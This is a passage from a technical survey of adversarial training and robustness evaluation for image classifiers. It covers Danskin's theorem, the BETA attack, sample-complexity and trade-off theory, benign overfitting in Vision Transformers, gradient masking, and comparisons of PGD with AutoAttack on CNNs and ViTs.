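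| Step | First loss, s + 2t | Second loss, s − 2t | Worst-case loss ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against the first gradient | −5η | 3η | 3η |
| Against the second gradient | 3η | −5η | 3η |
| Against the average gradient | −η | −η | −η |

When two perturbations both maximise the loss, training on only one can make the model more vulnerable to the other. Danskin's formula gives the correct directional derivative of the worst-case loss only if it includes both perturbations.

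Exact ties are probably rare in real networks, but near-ties cause similar trouble. If the second loss were s − 2t − 0.01, the first perturbation would be the only maximiser at the starting point. A small enough step against its gradient would then lower ρ, but any η above about 0.0033 would still raise ρ.

Near-ties in loss between different perturbations seem to be common. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that attacks on the same image from different starting points reach perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses.

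Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative update, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It computes several adversarial examples and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes, searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the example above, equal weights give the average gradient (1, 0), and stepping against it is the steepest descent.

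Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training in networks with smooth activations and no BatchNorm (a layer that rescales values using batch statistics). PGD performed better in networks with ReLU and BatchNorm, a common combination in CNNs, and the researchers could not explain why. Cevher said in a lecture that the lack of guaranteed descent does not seem to matter in practice.

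Running a new attack before each update may be part of the reason. The step against the first gradient raises the worst-case loss and makes the second perturbation the worst, so a new attack finds it. The next step, against the second gradient, brings t back to zero and ρ to −2η, which leaves the worst-case loss lower than it was before the two updates.

### Cross-entropy and classification error

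Danskin's theorem applies to the loss, not to the classification errors that determine robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that an attack can exactly maximize the cross-entropy and still miss an adversarial example.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose there are ten classes and two possible perturbations. Under the first, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy is 2.21. Under the second, the model gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71, so the attack would choose the first perturbation.

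The same loss does not cause this problem in ordinary training. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it limits the error, but raising it does not necessarily raise the error.

If the maximum cross-entropy over an image's allowed perturbations is below log 2, the network classifies every perturbed version correctly. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that training on perturbations that maximize cross-entropy does not guarantee any improvement in robustness is therefore too strong as a general statement. But the log 2 guarantee does not cover the many attacked images that adversarially trained networks still misclassify on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

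Their alternative gives the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the attack maximises the margin

$$M_j(\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta)$$

where f_j is the network's score for class j and f_y its score for the correct class. If the largest margin over all classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the perturbation that produces it is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, none exists, apart from ties between scores. The network still trains by minimising cross-entropy on the perturbation that the attack finds.

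Robey and colleagues call this attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 and tested them with APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
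| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA and PGD training are almost equally robust. BETA's benefit is clearer at the end of training, when the PGD model has lost nearly two points of robust accuracy and the BETA models almost none. Robey and colleagues take this as evidence that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training.

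BETA also requires a lot of computation because it runs a separate attack for every wrong class, which means nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet-1K. The comparison gives both methods the same number of steps, so BETA uses more computation than PGD.

### The amount of data needed

Even a perfect solution to the training problem applies only to the training images. Ludwig Schmidt and co-authors, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), studied how many examples a model needs before its robustness carries over to new ones. They used a simple model in which two classes form Gaussian clouds around opposite centres:

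$$y\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here θ* is an unknown vector with d entries, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. At the chosen noise level, a single training example is enough for high clean accuracy, but robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations requires the number of examples to grow roughly in proportion to √d (lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics*, 2023). No training algorithm can avoid this limit, because it comes from the information in the data.

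A numerical example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. The classifier averages its training examples, after flipping the sign of those with label −1, and uses the result as its weights w. Its score for a new input is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, which for ε = 0.5 gives:

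| Training examples | Average clean score | Standard deviation | Reduction from attack | Average score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,600 | 20,300 | −10,300 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 560 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When the classifier is trained on one example, each weight is mostly noise. On a clean input, the noise largely cancels across the 10,000 entries, so the classifier is nearly always right. But an attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. Averaging 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight tenfold, which makes the classifier robust.

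The theorem proves that a large gap can exist even in a very easy classification problem. It assumes Gaussian classes and a particular noise level. Photographs do not form two spherical Gaussian classes, and their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so √d does not estimate how many more photographs a network needs.

### When robustness costs clean accuracy

More data would close the gap in the Gaussian model, but Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that robust models may unavoidably lose some clean accuracy. They observed that clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget used in training grew, even when the training batches also contained unaltered images. They also constructed a classification problem in which no amount of data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

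Each input in this problem has one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label y 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 predicts it correctly 99.9% of the time.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, an attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of these features then usually has the wrong sign, and its accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same budget is far too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

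No classifier can combine the advantages of both. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature disagrees with the label, and a very accurate classifier must follow the weak features on these. But an attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like one of these clean inputs from the other class, so a classifier that labels the clean input correctly will mislabel the attacked one. Attacked inputs of this type are 19 times as common (95% against 5%), so robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

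The proof depends on the strong feature being wrong for some inputs while the weak features carry the missing information. Real images may not be like this. If no perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label, a perfect classifier would have 100% clean and 100% robust accuracy, so a trade-off would not be unavoidable. The decline that Tsipras and co-authors measured could then come from limited data, limited models or imperfect training.

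TRADES splits the robust error into natural error and boundary error. Both can be zero, so the split does not imply a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues also derived a differentiable upper bound on the robust error and proved that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution and classifier. This supports TRADES as a general training objective, but it does not show how large any trade-off is on photographs.

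### Benign overfitting in a simplified Vision Transformer

None of these results depends on how a ViT processes an image, but *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model with attention. Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still performs well on new data. Earlier work had proved that it can occur under adversarial training in linear models and two-layer networks.

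In this data model, each input consists of M tokens, each a vector of d numbers. The first token is the signal, which is one of two fixed perpendicular vectors of length ‖μ‖, depending on the label. The other tokens are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, perpendicular to both signals. This simplifies an image in which some patches show the object and others show only background.

The model has one self-attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer:

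$$f(X)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\text{softmax}\big(x_l^\top W_Q W_K^\top X^\top\big)\,X\,W_V\,w_O$$

The rows of X are the tokens x₁ to x_M, and the sign of f(X) is the predicted class. Training changes the query, key and value matrices but not the output weights w_O.

The attacker can move every token by an ℓ2 distance of up to τ. An ℓ∞ limit on pixel changes also limits the ℓ2 change in each patch. For ViT-B/16, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows each patch to change by up to 0.43.

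The main condition concerns the number of training examples N and the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), which compares the length of the signal with the typical length of a noise token. The analysis finds three ranges for the attack budget, where d_h is the length of a query and κ is the target training loss:

| Budget per token τ | Condition on N·SNR² | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h | At least a constant | Attention learns to favour the signal |
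| Above that, up to the order of ‖μ‖ | At least the order of 1/κ | Attention stays almost uniform and the model acts as a linear one |
| ‖μ‖ or more | None | Every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% |

In the middle range, the perturbations cancel the differences between signal and noise that attention would otherwise learn from. The model can still become robust, but the bound on its training time is about M times larger.

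In the first two ranges, the robust training loss falls to κ with high probability. The test errors also satisfy

$$\text{clean error}\le e^{-C\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^2},\qquad \text{robust error}\le e^{-C(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2/\sigma^2}$$

for some constant C. The attack thus has the same effect on the bound as shortening the signal by τ. If τ is half of ‖μ‖, the exponent is a quarter as large, so a clean bound of e⁻²⁰ becomes a robust bound of e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

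The proof assumes that the attack finds the exact worst perturbation. It also requires d, the number of numbers in each token, to be at least on the order of N²d_h/κ², which is far more than the number of training examples. ViT-B/16 has 768 numbers per token, while ImageNet-1K has 1.28 million training images.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data, using 2 to 22 training examples, each with 16 tokens of 1,024 numbers. They trained the simplified model with 20-step PGD and a budget of 0.05‖μ‖. As predicted, the boundary between low and high robust accuracy followed a curve of constant N·SNR². Even here, N²d_h is about 62,000 at the largest N, well above the token dimension of 1,024, so the pattern may extend beyond the conditions of the proof. The theorem shows only that a large enough N·SNR² is sufficient, so the evidence that it is also necessary comes from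 the experiments.

They also used images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They rescaled each image to an ℓ2 length of 5 and added Gaussian noise to control the SNR. They trained both a small ViT with two attention layers and ViT-Base, and report that the results agreed with the theory across datasets, architectures and attacks.

These tests show that a real ViT responds to added noise much as the simplified model does, but not that ordinary photographs meet the condition. An object in a photograph usually covers many patches, its appearance varies, and the background often helps predict the label, so there is no single vector μ to measure. This also limits the paper's advice to keep τ below the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, since nobody knows that value for a photograph.

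The simplified model also has no position embeddings, separate MLP or stack of blocks, and it starts from small random weights. The theorem therefore does not cover clean pre-training, the choice between a patch stem and a convolutional stem, or whether a ViT is more robust than a CNN trained the same way.

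## Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Much of the theory of adversarial training assumes that the attack finds the worst allowed perturbation. PGD is not guaranteed to find it, but Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack will find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.

They compared this restriction to one in cryptography, where researchers prove security only against attackers with limited computing time. They thought it was reasonable to limit attackers to first-order methods because nearly all optimisation in machine learning uses such methods.

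Two other claims often accompany the conjecture: that training on PGD examples also protects a network against other attacks, and that testing with PGD is enough to measure robustness. Either claim could be false even if the conjecture were true. For instance, Robey and colleagues argued that an attack can maximise cross-entropy exactly and still miss an adversarial example.

### The landscape experiment

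Mądry and colleagues compared the heights of the loss peaks that PGD reaches from different starting points. They took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each one, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

For each image and network, PGD's final losses fell within a narrow range, with no outliers. The peaks it found were about as far apart as two random points within the budget, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at ℓ∞ 8/255. Along a straight line from one peak to another, the loss dipped in the middle, so the peaks were separate, but it stayed well above its value at a random point.

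This result suggests that the starting point has little effect on the loss PGD reaches. It is weaker evidence about other attacks, because all the runs used the same method. The runs could also have missed a higher peak that few starting points lead to. With 100,000 starts, they would miss such a peak about 4% of the time if one start in 30,000 led to it, but about 90% of the time if one in a million did. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argued that first-order methods would have difficulty finding them.

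Debenedetti and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on a robust ResNet-50 and on XCiT-S12, a small XCiT they had adversarially trained on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255. They attacked 32 images from 20 random starts each, using between 1 and 500 PGD steps. On both networks, different starts gave very similar losses for the same image. The loss reached its maximum only in attacks with at least 100 steps.

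### More steps and more starts

Although the losses are similar, extra steps and starts can still change the measured robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues attacked their PGD-trained MNIST network at ℓ∞ 0.3 with several versions of PGD:

| Steps | Random starts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The strongest version found adversarial examples for about 390 more of the 10,000 test images than the weakest, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. A small difference in loss can change the predicted label. With two classes, lowering the probability of the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 raises the loss only from 0.67 to 0.71 but makes the prediction wrong.

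Extra starts also help because an attack with 20 starts needs only one of them to succeed. If each start had an independent 10% chance of success on an image, at least one of 20 starts would succeed 88% of the time.

The same network also withstood PGD with a loss that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner had proposed. This loss is the margin between the highest wrong score and the correct score. With 40 steps and one start, robust accuracy was 94.0%, slightly higher than with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, robust accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy. These results support the claim that PGD training protects against other attacks, but only for attacks that are variants of PGD.

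Square Attack is a more independent test because it uses random search and no gradients. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran it on the MNIST network with 5,000 queries per image. It reduced robust accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for a 100-step gradient attack on cross-entropy.

The gradient attack missed adversarial examples that a random search found. This does not contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients. The network was still highly robust under both attacks.

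### Comparison with exact verification

Comparing attacks shows which is stronger, but not how many adversarial examples they all miss. For small networks, a verifier can determine this number exactly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the search for an adversarial example as a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

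An ℓ∞ limit and a network's linear layers already have this form. The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, y = max(x, 0). Suppose that, within the budget, the input x to a unit always lies between l and u. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and y = 0. If l is at least zero, it is always on and y = x. Otherwise, the verifier adds a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off:

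$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge x,\qquad y\le u\,a,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

Setting a to 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a to 1 forces y to equal x. A solver then searches for an allowed image on which a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. It either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, unless it reaches the time limit of 20 minutes per image.

The solver's running time depends mainly on how many ReLUs could be either on or off. In a PGD-trained MNIST network with 400 ReLUs, only 55 on average could be either, and the solver took less than four seconds per image.

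Tjeng and colleagues compared the verifier with PGD on networks from several training methods. "Certified" training in the table below minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. The table gives robust accuracy under ℓ∞ limits, with a range where the solver ran out of time on some images:

| Dataset | Network and training | Budget ε | PGD | Verifier |
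|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, PGD | 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| MNIST | CNN, PGD | 0.1 | 95.9% | 92.8–95.8% |
| MNIST | CNN, certified | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | CNN, certified | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| MNIST | CNN, certified | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| MNIST | CNN, certified | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, certified | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by only 0.7 points on the fully connected PGD-trained network. On the certified CNNs, the overestimate grew from 0.3 points at ε = 0.1 to almost 10 points at ε = 0.4.

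PGD was most likely to fail on images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. Tjeng and colleagues suggest that adversarial regions take up less of the allowed space around these images, so fewer random starts lead to them. They point out that someone could therefore make a network look more robust than it is by training it so that many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the budget.

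These results do not extend directly to modern image models. The CIFAR-10 ResNet had about 107,000 ReLUs but classified only 27% of clean images correctly. The method also requires every layer to be piecewise linear, which rules out the softmax and smooth activations in a standard ViT. Most of the evidence about what PGD misses on ViTs therefore comes from stronger attacks.

PGD can also rank networks in the wrong order. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) describes cases where training with larger perturbations raised a network's verified accuracy at a fixed test budget but lowered its accuracy under PGD. The units in these networks output only one of two values, so their true gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD must approximate it. Such reversals may be rarer in ordinary networks.

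### Gradient masking

Missing or misleading gradients can also make an ordinary network look robust. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before classifying the image. A small change to a pixel usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move from its starting point. An attacker who pushes enough pixels past a rounding threshold may still change the label.

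Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from the design of a defence. They describe three causes and a way to attack each:

| Problem | Typical cause | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Run the step normally, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
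| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the image or network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Exploding or vanishing gradients | An optimisation loop that processes the image first | Rewrite the search in terms of a variable that avoids differentiating through the loop |

Rounding barely changes an image, so its simplest smooth approximation is the identity function. The attack rounds the image and runs the classifier on the result, but computes the gradient as if rounding had no effect. This gradient is approximate, so the attack may need more steps, but averaging over many of them still tends to raise the loss.

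Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks reduced the robust accuracy of six of these seven to between 0% and 9%, when tested without the adversarial training that some of them had added. The seventh, an MNIST defence, fell to 55%.

One of the other two defences was PGD training, which had a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, close to what Mądry and colleagues had measured. The other was cascade adversarial training, which trains a network on one-step attacks and on multi-step examples computed on another network. Its robust accuracy was only 15% at 0.015, about half the budget.

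Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of gradient masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

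The last sign points to a faulty attack because, with a large enough budget, an attacker can replace any image with another. On a 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.5 per pixel can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues shows the second sign to a small degree, since Square Attack found more adversarial examples than a white-box attack did. On their CIFAR-10 network, white-box attacks were stronger, leaving about 44% robust accuracy compared with 53.1% under Square Attack.

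Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the five signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers still came to treat the list as a conclusive test. Popovic and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network, and concluded that a defence can show none of the signs even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

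### How AutoAttack improves on PGD

The countermeasures above require an attacker to study each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that needed no adjustment, and identified PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy as two common reasons it fails.

They replaced the fixed step with Auto-PGD, or APGD, which starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and then takes smaller ones to refine the best result. The first step size is 2ε, or 16/255 at a budget of 8/255. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

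1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
2. The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change at that check.

After each halving of the step size, APGD returns to the best point it has found so far. Each update also includes part of the previous one, which keeps the large early steps from changing direction too abruptly. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

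The choice of loss matters because the gradient of cross-entropy can vanish when a network is very confident. If z is the list of scores and p the list of probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the probability of the correct class is close to 1, every term is close to zero. If a two-class network gives the correct class a score of 2 and the wrong class a score of 0, the probability of the wrong class is 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 leaves the prediction unchanged but lowers this probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient is exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even though the network is no more robust.

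Croce and Hein avoid this problem with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where "logits" is another name for the scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss is positive only when the prediction is wrong, so raising it moves the image towards misclassification. The Carlini–Wagner margin has the same numerator but no denominator, so its size depends on the scale of the scores.

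AutoAttack runs its four attacks with these settings:

- **APGD-CE** maximises cross-entropy for 100 steps.
- **APGD-T** runs APGD separately towards each of nine wrong classes, with a version of DLR that compares the correct class with the target class.
- **FAB-T** searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label to each of nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** tries up to 5,000 random changes and uses only the model's scores.

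On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class. On ImageNet-1K, they are only the nine highest-scoring of the 999 wrong classes, which saves computation but could miss some adversarial examples.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The reduction was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a PGD attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

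The results for five CIFAR-10 models show why the test includes several attacks. The first two models use standard PGD training and TRADES. The others come from Atzmon, Pang and Xiao, each with co-authors. The budget is ℓ∞ 8/255 for standard PGD training and the Pang model, and 0.031 for the rest:

| Model | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
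| Standard PGD training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| TRADES | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.5% | 59.4% | 53.1% | 56.4% |
| Atzmon | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The standard PGD-trained model and TRADES scored only about three points below their reported figures. This is good evidence that PGD training protects against other attacks with the same norm and budget. But the Pang model would look highly robust if tested only with cross-entropy attacks, even though APGD-T succeeded against it on every image.

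The Atzmon model had vanishing gradients, with almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient equal to zero. Dividing its scores by a constant made PGD much more effective. FAB-T found no adversarial examples for the Xiao model, while Square Attack found many.

Croce and Hein also compared the effect of a better search with that of a better loss. They averaged robust accuracy over 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, on several datasets and at several budgets. The version of PGD in the table is the one that most often gave the lowest accuracy:

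| Search | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | 54.8% | 50.5% |
| APGD | 54.0% | 48.5% |

Changing the search lowered the average by one or two points, while changing the loss lowered it by four to six. APGD also reached higher cross-entropy than PGD at every step size tested on the standard PGD-trained and TRADES models, so PGD is not strictly the strongest first-order attack. Still, improving the search had only a small average effect, which is broadly consistent with the conjecture that other first-order attacks cannot do much better than PGD. Changing the loss had a larger effect, which shows why PGD on cross-entropy alone is not a reliable measure of robustness.

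AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. Most models have no proof of robustness to compare its results with, but one MNIST model was trained with a method that provides one. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, at least 93.32% of test images are provably robust, while 93.96% were still correctly classified after AutoAttack. The true figure lies between the two, so AutoAttack's estimate was at most 0.64 percentage points too high.

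Models with random components can need a modified version of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients at each APGD step. Croce and Hein used it on three such models and measured lower robust accuracy than reported for all three. For one of them, on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, they measured 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%.

RobustBench limits this problem by restricting which models it accepts. A model must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to the image, give the same output each time and not run an optimisation loop during classification. These rules correspond closely to the three causes of obfuscated gradients. The leaderboard also lowers a model's score if another attack finds adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

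Some researchers still rely on PGD for their final measurements. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) describe PGD with random restarts as approximating the strongest first-order attack. They tested their models with FGSM, PGD and a Carlini–Wagner attack, but not AutoAttack. Their best MNIST model had about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20, and a stronger test could lower this figure. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of nine earlier MNIST models at ℓ∞ 0.3, by one to seven percentage points for eight of them and by 64 for the ninth.

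### Results on Vision Transformers

Mo and colleagues tested adversarially trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 with both PGD and AutoAttack. The "margin" column uses 20 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss:

| Model | Training | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Standard | 52.98% | 52.71% | 51.11% | 49.06% |
| ViT-S | Standard | 50.86% | 50.73% | 48.22% | 46.37% |
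| Swin-B | Standard | 50.19% | 49.88% | 48.22% | 46.89% |
| Swin-Ti | TRADES | 49.30% | 49.23% | 46.45% | 45.74% |
| Swin-Ti | MART | 49.82% | 49.71% | 46.10% | 44.54% |

For ViT-B, using five times as many PGD steps lowered robust accuracy by only 0.27 points, while changing the loss lowered it by 1.87 points and AutoAttack lowered it by 3.92. So a plateau in accuracy as steps increase is weak evidence that an attack has found nearly all the adversarial examples. The gap was smaller on Imagenette at the same budget, where accuracy was 68.8% under PGD-20 and 67.0% under AutoAttack.

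The gap also varies between models, so PGD-20 and AutoAttack can rank them differently. ViT-S is ahead of Swin-B under PGD-20 but behind it under AutoAttack. On Swin-Ti, MART beats TRADES by half a point under PGD-20 and loses by 1.2 points under AutoAttack. Differences this small could change with another training run.

Debenedetti and colleagues encountered a similar reversal with larger XCiT models on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255. They first trained XCiT-L12, the largest model, on one-step attacks. It scored slightly higher than the mid-sized XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD, but lower under the stronger attacks:

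| Model | PGD-10 | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-M12 | 51.50% | 47.58% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12, one-step training | 52.22% | 46.14% | 43.78% |

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, as APGD-CE does, so the six-point drop for XCiT-L12 probably comes from APGD-CE's longer, adaptive search. PGD-10 missed a weakness large enough to change the ranking, though the model did not suffer catastrophic overfitting, the complete loss of robustness that sometimes follows one-step training. When Debenedetti and colleagues retrained XCiT-L12 on two-step attacks, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose to 47.60%, above XCiT-M12's.

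They also checked whether gradient masking was making XCiT-S12 look more robust than it was. As they increased the attack budget, the model's robust accuracy fell steadily and reached about zero at 16/255. They then examined which parts of AutoAttack succeeded on 5,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. The two APGD attacks left 2,345 images correctly classified. FAB-T found an adversarial example for one of these, and Square Attack found none for the remaining 2,344.

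A gradient-free attack would probably have found more if the gradients had been badly misleading, so this is good evidence against severe masking. However, the counts imply a robust accuracy of 46.9%, while the paper's main results give 41.78% for XCiT-S12, or 2,089 images. The counts may come from a different version of the model.

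## Attacks on Vision Transformers trained in the ordinary way

ViTs and CNNs trained only on unaltered images have almost no robustness at the perturbation budgets common in adversarial training. Several early studies reported that ViTs were harder to attack, but this advantage appears mainly at much smaller budgets, and differences in training account for at least part of it.

### Small and standard budgets

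Shao and colleagues attacked publicly available ImageNet models with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. SEResNet50 is a CNN that reweights its feature channels for each image.

| Model | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
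| DeiT-S | 77.7% | 30.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| SEResNet50 | 75.7% | 21.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so rounding the attacked image to whole levels would erase the change. At 0.003, still less than one level, ViT-S/16 loses most of its robustness. Its nearest adversarial examples are typically a little farther away than the ResNet's, but for nearly every image they are well within the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 (about 0.016).

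The size of the advantage also depends on the attack. Under 40-step PGD at 0.001, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S scored 42.4% and 40.0%, not far below ViT-B/16's 48.9%. AutoAttack lowered ViT-B/16's score by 9 points, ConvNeXt-S's by 27 and Swin-S's by 32.

Shao and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to compare models, which gives a guarantee that does not depend on any particular attack. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, removes most of the noise with a denoising network, and takes the most common prediction. A statistical bound then gives an ℓ2 radius within which that prediction almost certainly cannot change. At a radius of 0.4, which covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.001, certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16 and 31.4% for ResNet-50. But the ViT was also 17 points more accurate on noisy, denoised images with no attack, so the gap may mostly reflect how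 well each model handles leftover noise.

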